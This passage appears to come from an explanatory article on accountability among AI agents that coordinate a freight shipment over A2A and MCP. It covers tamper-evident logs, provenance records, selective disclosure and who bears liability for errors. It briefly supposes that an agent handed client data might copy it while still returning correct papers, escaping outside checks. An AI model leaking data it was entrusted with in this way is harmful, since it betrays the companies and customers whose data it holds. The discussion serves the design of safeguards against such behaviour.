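A tamper-evident log makes later changes to a record detectable. Each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone changes one entry, the later codes no longer match. If the shipping firm sends the latest code to the manufacturer each evening, it can't rewrite that day's quotes afterwards without the manufacturer being able to tell. But the log shows only whether entries were changed, so it wouldn't reveal that the shipping agent had recorded a false weight in the first place.

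A record of where an answer came from is also useful. Eon's developers found that A2A carries too little of this information for a second person to check an answer, and wrote an extension to add it. The Agentic AI Foundation account gives the example of a report that tasks "succeeded 41,203 times last week", which is hard to rely on without knowing how the successes were counted. A freight quote could similarly include the date of the rate table, the weight used and the surcharges applied.

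This kind of evidence can conflict with opaque execution, which protects trade secrets and customers' data. Lotfi and colleagues point out that opaque execution also prevents the client agent from seeing what happens to the data and credentials it hands over.

This matters less when someone can check the result from outside. The manufacturer can confirm a booking with the carrier and a declaration with the customs authority, so it has little need to see the agent's reasoning. These checks don't reveal a data leak, because an agent can copy the data and still return correct papers. The best protection against leaks is to send less data. The customs agent needs the value of the castings, but not the name of the customer who will buy the finished machines.

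With selective disclosure, an issuer signs a document so that the holder can reveal some fields and hide others without invalidating the signature. The broker could prove that it has a valid licence without revealing its other clients.

### Who pays when the job goes wrong?

If the customs agent files the castings under the wrong category and the manufacturer receives a $20,000 penalty, neither A2A nor MCP specifies who bears the loss. That depends on the applicable law, the contracts between the companies and the source of the mistake. The purchasing agent may have described the goods badly, the shipping agent may have shortened the description, or the customs agent may have misread it.

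A company probably can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the case involved one company and its own chatbot, so it offers little guidance on how a manufacturer, a shipping firm and a broker should divide a loss.

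A signed authorisation would help the manufacturer show what it had agreed to, and matching logs would help all three companies find the mistake. The manufacturer and the shipping firm should also agree in a contract, before the shipping agent may pass work to anyone else, on which subcontractors it may use, which records each side must keep, and who pays if a subcontractor's agent makes a mistake.
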